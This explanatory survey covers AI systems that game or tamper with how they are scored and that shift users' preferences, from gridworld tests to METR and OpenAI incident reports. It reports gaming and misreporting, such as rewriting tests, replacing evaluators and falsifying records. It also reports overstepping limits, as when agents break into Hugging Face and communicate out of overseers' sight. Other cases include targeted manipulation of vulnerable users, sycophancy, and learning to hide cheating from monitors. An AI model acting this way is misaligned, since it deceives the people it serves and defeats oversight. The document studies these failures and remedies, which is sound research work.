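Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests, to see which training methods lead a learner to seek such gains. In both, the designers want the learner to consider only the current step.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. If the learner always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number, its predictions of that number get worse, adding about 0.25 to its expected squared error, but it removes the whole error of 1 on the second. Its total expected error falls from 2 to about 1.25.

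The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should defect, so cooperating counts as failing this test.

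Learners almost always passed both tests under ordinary gradient training. They often failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This resembles the quarterly contest between forecasting programs described earlier. The reward hadn't changed, and each learner still trained only on the current step. Failures were more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners, and with more frequent selection.

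One of the two causes they found is that selection can depend on rewards further in the future than those the learners are trained to maximize. When the researchers replaced population-based training with another outer method that added up rewards over several steps, learners failed again, but they passed when this method counted the reward from only one step.

The other cause is a misleading correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it is already receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation, and selection credits its current behaviour instead. Q-learning can fail this way even without outer selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, although it was supposed to maximise only the current reward. Its rewards are mostly 0 while it mostly cooperates and mostly −½ while it mostly defects, so cooperating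 can look as good as defecting.

### Swapping learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the benefit then goes to the next learner placed there, which may be competing with it for selection. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, but learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

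Swapping failed in a more realistic setting, a simulated news recommender. In this simulation, showing users an article always makes them more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Some of this drift would happen under any recommender, so comparing recommenders with the same accuracy gives better evidence. In that comparison, those from population-based training caused more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

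Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran this simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) and found a reason for the failure. Swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, so they showed users more of what those users already liked, and the drift increased.

### Whose preferences should count?

If a system's actions change what a person wants, its designers have to decide which version of the person should judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add a variable, θ, to the usual model of reinforcement learning. θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, and each value of θ has its own reward function.

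In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so he gives the first theory a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. If the system is scored by the reward Bob gives at each step, three steps earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

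Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a drawback in each:

| Who or what judges the system | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | The system can do anything that the person will later approve of |
| The person at the start | The system may keep the person from changing their mind |
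| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't help them improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
| The person at each moment, provided their preferences develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | The system is less capable, and still favours influence that pays immediately |
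| One set of preferences that the designers declare correct | The designers have to make the moral choice |
| Every possible version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | The system may be able to do nothing |

If the system is judged by Bob's initial preferences, its behavior depends on what those preferences are. It leaves him alone if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and pulls him back if he loses interest.

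A system that always serves a person's initial preferences may still change them. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to become a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him. He becomes a poet and hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self wanted it. An agent that scores the future with today's reward function has the same weakness, because achieving today's goal may change the person.

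Limiting how far ahead the system plans helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. As with tampering on the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a shorter horizon can remove the incentive for influence that increases reward only later. But clickbait increases reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

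The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers would also fit a child who hates piano lessons at first and comes to love them, and in that case many people would want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective is best in every case, but they point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled the question.

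### Language models trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model is trained on ratings from users it can influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

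They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing the failure. The model learned to claim success, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave higher ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and more users went ahead.
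- In political conversations, the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

The advice conversations come closest to changing a person to get a better score, because the rating rises through what the user does afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. Encouraging a user who already wants drugs is a way of gaming approval, and lying about a booking falsifies the information the user bases a rating on. Talking the user out of the trip removes the task itself.

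Few real users would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because the prompt described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The model also targeted susceptible users when the prompt didn't say they were gullible.

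Even a small group of susceptible users can make harmful encouragement raise the average rating, because the model can adapt to each user. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 0.5 but lowers everyone else's by 0.5. If the model had to encourage everyone, the average rating would change by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48. If it can encourage only the susceptible users, the average rises by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The developers would hardly notice such a small rise, but no drop in other users' ratings would offset it.

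### Which safeguards failed?

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up to 75% of the total, but it improved the model's results on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Those tests had often missed the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores matched those from before training.

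The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to recognise. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it missed.

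The results also held for Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons lead to more manipulation. They did not test real users.

Later work trained models on feedback from real users and found a much cruder problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "Love Reactions". Users had often given these to affectionate goodbyes, so the model began to say goodbye too often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reactions, and to 2.8% with a heavy weight, under which it sometimes said "bye" repeatedly. This is gaming because the model copied a phrase that people had liked and didn't need to change anyone's preferences.

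One response is to measure more than a single reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it. Safeguards against subtler manipulation remain weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training models to make true statements can also reward deception that is harder to detect, much as the booking filter did.

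### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

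The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions.

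In this case, the model gamed users' approval. Users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model can earn better ratings by agreeing more, even if users' preferences stay the same. Some of the behaviour OpenAI describes could easily influence people, and may have done so, but OpenAI reports no evidence that users' preferences changed or that any such change made later ratings easier to earn.

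The choice of which version to release may have created a stronger incentive than the ratings did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's preferred candidate won its user tests because people came back more often. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that releasing an update only if it improves retention works like a step of reinforcement learning. This release rule is also an outer selection loop like the one Krueger and colleagues tested. This week's conversations affect whether people return next week, so the rule can favour a model that makes its users dependent, even if training rewarded only single replies. But one choice between a few candidates selects much less strongly than hundreds of rounds of population-based training.

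In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to resent, but the longer horizon could also reward slower kinds of influence that short-term ratings missed.

### Evidence from real users

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active, and their political opinions moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, according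 to figures quoted in a post about the paper. The researchers found no detectable effect on which party users identified with.

Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found little effect on political attitudes when researchers turned the algorithm off. But those users had already spent time with the algorithm, and the X experiment suggests that its effects can last. When users in the X experiment went back to a chronological feed, their opinions did not simply return to where they had been, possibly because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts whose posts they continued to see.

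So a real recommender can change people's opinions. The experiment doesn't show that their new opinions made them easier to predict or please, or that X's training favoured the algorithm for that reason. To find out, researchers would need to compare versions of the algorithm with and without the incentive, and follow the same users long enough to see whether they became more predictable. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains why such evidence is scarce. Platforms restrict what researchers can do, field studies are usually short, and simulations depend on their assumptions.

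For chatbots, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes closer to showing the full mechanism. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. But the experiment doesn't show that the change in their intentions caused this approval, since people may simply have enjoyed being told they were right.

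Data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude show a similar pattern in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compared the ratings of conversations that might disempower the user with those of all rated conversations and found that users tended to rate the risky ones favourably. It warns that training on such ratings could create bad incentives. The ratings reflect only what users thought at the time, so they can't show whether anyone later regretted the conversation.

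Ratings can also change because some people stop giving them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users who noticed sycophancy stopped chatting with the model and used it only for practical tasks. If those users also stop rating its conversations, more of the remaining ratings will come from people who like flattery. The developers' data would then favour sycophancy more strongly, even though nobody's taste had changed.

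### Ignoring gains that pass through a person's opinions

Designers can try to remove the incentive to change people without deciding what people ought to want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Their path-specific objective gives an agent no credit for reward it gains by changing the delicate part.

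Let a be an action, ā a harmless default action, and Z the delicate variable. An ordinary agent maximises the reward it expects from a, including the effect of a on Z. A path-specific agent maximises

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the value Z would have had after the default action. For the news site, this means scoring tomorrow's clicks as if today's article had left the reader's interests alone. Two days of angry articles then score 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and two days of gardening still score 1.0, so the site has no reason to change her.

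In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it takes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to where the person actually is.

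Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on the simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as the delicate variable. They tested three ways of estimating how those interests would have developed: holding them at their starting values, assuming a simple natural trend, or simulating a recommender that chose at random. All three reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary population-based training, with little loss of accuracy. The simulated random recommender worked slightly better than the other two.

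Some drift remained, because the method removes only the incentive to cause it. Suppose the news reader already clicks on angry articles 60% of the time. The path-specific site will choose them only to get today's clicks, but her interest will still rise to 90%. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove this. The delicate variable was not stable in the simulation, since even random recommendations changed what users liked.

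Z_ā, the interests the reader would have had if the site had taken a default action, is also hard to estimate. The objective combines these imagined interests with the articles the site really chose, and nobody can observe that combination. Experiments alone generally can't identify its effects beyond a single step, so designers need further assumptions or an accurate simulator. They also have to choose the default action. If they choose last year's recommender, the method treats whatever that recommender would have done to readers as natural.

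Finally, designers have to decide which variables to protect. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but let the recommender gain from users' loyalty, because they thought good service should earn it. A chatbot's users may return because its advice helped them or because they have come to depend on it. Protecting their loyalty would remove the incentive to make them dependent, but the chatbot would also no longer be rewarded when users return because it helped them.

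## Do current language models tamper with how they are scored?

Developers now train language models on many tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The tests, the script that runs them and the record of the results are all part of the reward process. A model that can run commands on the same computer may be able to access any of them.

Suppose a model has to write a fast sorting program. If it finds the expected answers in a file and has its program print them, it is gaming its reward. If it interferes with the clock that the scoring script reads, that is input tampering, and if it replaces the script with one that passes every program, that is reward-function tampering.

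Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which score a model but don't train it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, points out that a model gets no reward for cheating on such a test. The model probably learned the habit in training, where similar tricks did earn reward. Interfering with an evaluation's scorer would be reward tampering in the strict sense only if the score were also used to train the model.

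### From flattery to editing the reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the first controlled experiment in which a language model went from gaming its reward to tampering with it. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments, each with a more serious opportunity to cheat than the one before:

1. In the earliest environment, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. This is gaming.
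2. In later ones, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. This is input tampering, because the checklist told the grader what the model had done.
3. In the last one, it had access to a version of its own code and could edit the part that set its reward. The researchers only tested the model here and never trained it.

The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven trials it also changed a file to hide the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. If its true rate had been 0.003% or more, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been at most 5%, so the earlier environments probably made tampering dozens of times more common.

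The researchers then retrained the model not to flatter users. This reduced tampering substantially, but the model still tampered more than the comparison model. Adding standard training for helpful, honest and harmless answers made no significant difference.

The researchers never trained the model to edit its reward, but they rewarded dishonesty at every stage that led up to it. They also told the model that it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for its plans. The experiment shows that a model can generalise from rewarded dishonesty to editing its own reward. It is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, and Anthropic made no claim about the models then in public use.

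### Rewriting the tests during training

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) study tampering that feeds back into training. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models had permission to change the function that ran the tests, but no prompt encouraged them to do so.

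Both models went through the same phases in all five training runs:

- In roughly the first 10 training steps, many attempts rewrote the test function. Most failed, because the new tests still checked the answer and the model's own program couldn't pass them.
- Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, they went back to rewriting the test function, but now replaced the checks with lines that simply printed a message. These attempts earned full reward and soon dominated training.

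This is reward-function tampering. It arose without prompting, but only because the researchers had left the tests unprotected. Unlike the delivery robot, which tampered once in a million episodes, these models modified the test function from the first step, so training had plenty of tampering to reinforce. The early attempts may have been innocent, since programmers often write their own tests and a model trained on a lot of code might do the same out of habit. Training would still have reinforced whichever versions happened to pass.

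Wu and Tang find that the models return to tampering when honest work earns too little reward. On easier problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama solved fewer and did go back. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower they set this limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

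In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in the kind of training developers use for models they release. According to Rogero's summary in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), learning to reward-hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of AI safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

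The 2024 experiment led a model from mild cheating to worse cheating, but in this one the effects spread to behaviour with no obvious connection to the score. The result also means that developers who check such a model mainly by chatting with it could wrongly conclude that they had fixed the problem.

A remedy called inoculation prompting worked better. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, for example by saying in the prompt that the only aim is to make the tests pass, by any means. A model that then edits the tests is doing what the prompt allows, so training doesn't teach it to act against its instructions. Developers can still see which tests are easy to exploit. But the method permits cheating during training and is meant only to limit what the model learns from it.

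Rogero notes that researchers don't have a good understanding of why inoculation prompting works, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) later found that common interventions, including inoculation prompting, can hide misalignment "behind contextual triggers", so that it appears only in some situations.

### Old gridworlds with new players

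Developers seldom let outsiders retrain their largest models, so researchers need small environments where they can produce these failures on demand. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments from 2017, so that language models can play them as text. Some of these environments record both the reward the agent observes and the intended reward, which the agent never sees.

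They first tested four models without any further training. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the goal or what earned reward. These are the average scores for two of the models:

| Environment | GPT-5-mini: observed | GPT-5-mini: intended | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
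| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In Tomato Watering, an agent can stand on a tile that makes every tomato look watered, which is input tampering. The gap between the two scores suggests that the models used this tile. But the prompt never mentioned reward, so a model may have stepped there without knowing what the tile did.

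In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut, and the observed reward includes the penalty for it only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. They scored well on this flawed reward, but they weren't taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

Boat Race is harder to interpret as gaming. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two tiles, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps as intended. Stepping back and forth earned much less observed reward than completing laps, so it looks more like poor play than a successful exploit. Telling a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its intended score from −9.1 to 22.0, so its earlier failure came partly from missing instructions.

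A model can also get a good intended score by misunderstanding its environment. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well because it didn't avoid the tile that could shut it down, which it mistook for an object to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

The second part of the study is better evidence about training. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Observed reward rose, while intended reward didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models were initially good enough to find a locally rewarding strategy, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and finer assignment of credit to individual actions didn't solve this. Turner argues that an agent that explores little is unlikely to discover tampering, but in these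 environments exploring little kept the agents from discovering the intended behaviour.

### Cheating on METR's tests

OpenAI's o3 model cheated on METR's tasks in several ways, though nobody had trained it on those tasks or asked it to cheat. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, which is gaming. It also interfered with the timing so that its program appeared to run almost instantly, which is input tampering. In another task, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always gave a perfect score. That would have been reward-function tampering if the score had been used to train the model.

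METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder. Both rates may be too low, since METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other found.

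o3 could often identify its own plans as wrong. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, it consistently judged its actions acceptable.

Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR ran one task 20 times with each of five prompts. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when METR added a request not to cheat, fell to 70% with a request not to "reward hack", and rose to 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer probably intended. It was also 70% when the prompt said that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. With only 20 runs per prompt, these differences could easily be due to chance. METR knows of only one similar case among the people who attempted its tasks, even though they had a financial incentive to score well.

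By 2026, other evaluators were finding similar behaviour in newer models. Rogero lists several cases, most of which are gaming. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. The software company Cursor used another model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at real programming problems, and concluded that Opus had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

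The behaviour also occurs outside tests. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined records of people using coding agents and found that in nearly 2% of the records there were severe cases, where the agents had lied about succeeding or weakened the checks on their work.

Studies disagree, so it is still unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which uses impossible programming tasks, found the same trend, except for Claude models. *SpecBench*, which uses long programming tasks, found that more capable models cheat less often.

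### One model with three time horizons

Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both are gaming, because the model obtained information it shouldn't have had but didn't change the scoring rule.

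The estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

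Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding cheating runs leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most here. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

METR takes some comfort from how openly the model cheated, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It also cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post.

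### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

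Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. This was gaming, and it would have been enough. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. So they worked together on three ways to make a false solution look genuine:

- They tried to replace the program they were supposed to attack with an easier one. This would have changed the world to make the task easier.
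- They tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which is input tampering.
- They looked for ways to interfere with the grading itself, which would be reward-function tampering.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR judges that their main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, more than stealing answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* puts more weight on the search for solutions. Most of the agents already had the right flag, which fits METR's explanation better.

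OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's grader never ran the check the agents feared. They could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores. Like the o3 checkpoints that did whatever they believed their grader would reward, these agents acted on a belief about the grader, but their belief was false.

METR found falsified outputs in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. All of these were small tests, though larger falsifications might have been harder to notice. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. When the agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, METR found that they always meant to fool the automatic scorer and never mentioned people.

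Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a model acting only to raise its own score wouldn't do. But many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

### Why did the agents go so far?

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task. The conditions were unusual, though. The tasks were about hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Many tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wu and Tang's small models had also turned to tampering when honest work brought too little reward.

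Training had also reinforced this kind of behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that such cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the incident.

This part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that only OpenAI's report covers the events before and after that week. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from METR's report,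 although METR says it disclosed any important omissions.

### How strong is the evidence?

The sceptical case is that the clearest experiments are artificial and show low rates of tampering. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight dangerous properties, including reward hacking. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would apply to real use. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". The two studies behind that rating agree with each other, but they found low rates of reward hacking, and neither confirms that it arises under natural conditions.

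This grade rates the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. The assessment covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face incident. One of its criticisms is that no study reliably predicts what happens in real use. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to get such evidence responsibly for the most dangerous properties. The Hugging Face incident accidentally provided some evidence of this kind.

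It helps to separate the cases in which researchers set up the opportunity, or rewarded cheating beforehand, from those that arose during ordinary evaluations:

| | Set up by researchers | Arose in ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Echoing a user's views (Anthropic) | Finding hidden answers or tests (o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol); producing flags without solving the task (ExploitGym agents) |
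| Input tampering | Altering a checklist (Anthropic) | Distorting a timer (o3); falsifying records on a small scale (ExploitGym agents) |
| Reward-function tampering | Editing reward code (Anthropic); rewriting tests (Wu and Tang) | Replacing an evaluator (o3); looking for ways to interfere with grading, without success (ExploitGym agents) |

The objection that the conditions are artificial therefore doesn't hold for gaming, which is common in ordinary evaluations. It is stronger for reward-function tampering, because in both controlled experiments that produced such tampering, the researchers had given the model permission to change its scoring code.

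Even a low rate of tampering can add up when developers run a model many times. At the 0.14% rate in the 2024 experiment, 10,000 runs would include about 14 cases. The runs also may not be independent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and only a small share of them used the message board. But of the 533 already active on it when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A discovery by one agent can quickly change what hundreds of others do, and tests of single agents can't measure this.

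The incident is also limited as evidence because it is a single case without a control group, so we can't tell how much each condition contributed. The controlled experiments can separate causes, but their results may not carry over to real systems. Both kinds of evidence suggest that models cheat more when they can't make progress honestly and when training has rewarded cheating before.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

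The simplest remedy is to take away the opportunity to tamper. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing a model's permission to edit its tests is easier than the method they propose. According to Rogero, the sources generally agree that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. But when Qwen's developers blocked one way of looking up answers, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. The Hugging Face incident also started from a service the agents needed to install software, and OpenAI hadn't expected them to use it to communicate.

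Instructions have had mixed results. They did little to stop o3 from cheating, but in preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions from its coding product cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%. The two results concern different models and behaviour, and the second doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the figure.

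Developers can also penalise cheating during training whenever a monitor detects it. METR warns that this rewards a model for cheating in ways the monitor misses, and recommends fixing the flaw in the scoring instead. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. An agent in REALab had similarly learned to tamper without triggering its detector.

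Wu and Tang try to avoid this problem by monitoring the model's internal activity instead of its text. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they expressed taking a shortcut, and measured the average difference in the model's activity between them. This gave each attempt at a problem a shortcut score. If we pick one attempt that cheated and one that didn't, the cheating attempt has the higher score about 97% of the time. In one version of the method, the reward becomes

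reward − 2 × max(z, 0)

where z is how many standard deviations the attempt's score lies above the average for its group. An attempt that rewrites the tests can earn 3.5 points. If its z is 1, it keeps only 1.5, which is less than an honest solution earns but still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that fails.

This penalty suppressed cheating more reliably than removing the shortcut signal from the model's activity while it wrote its answers. After training, Wu and Tang counted how often the models rewrote their tests, so they would have caught a model that had learned to lower its shortcut score but still cheated. But they tested only two small models and one very recognisable way of cheating.

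Monitoring can also alert people without affecting the reward. METR built a classifier that looks for cheating in a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on a sample of 2,752 earlier queries to o3. METR read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that the model had been thinking about cheating. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It reached that conclusion after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.
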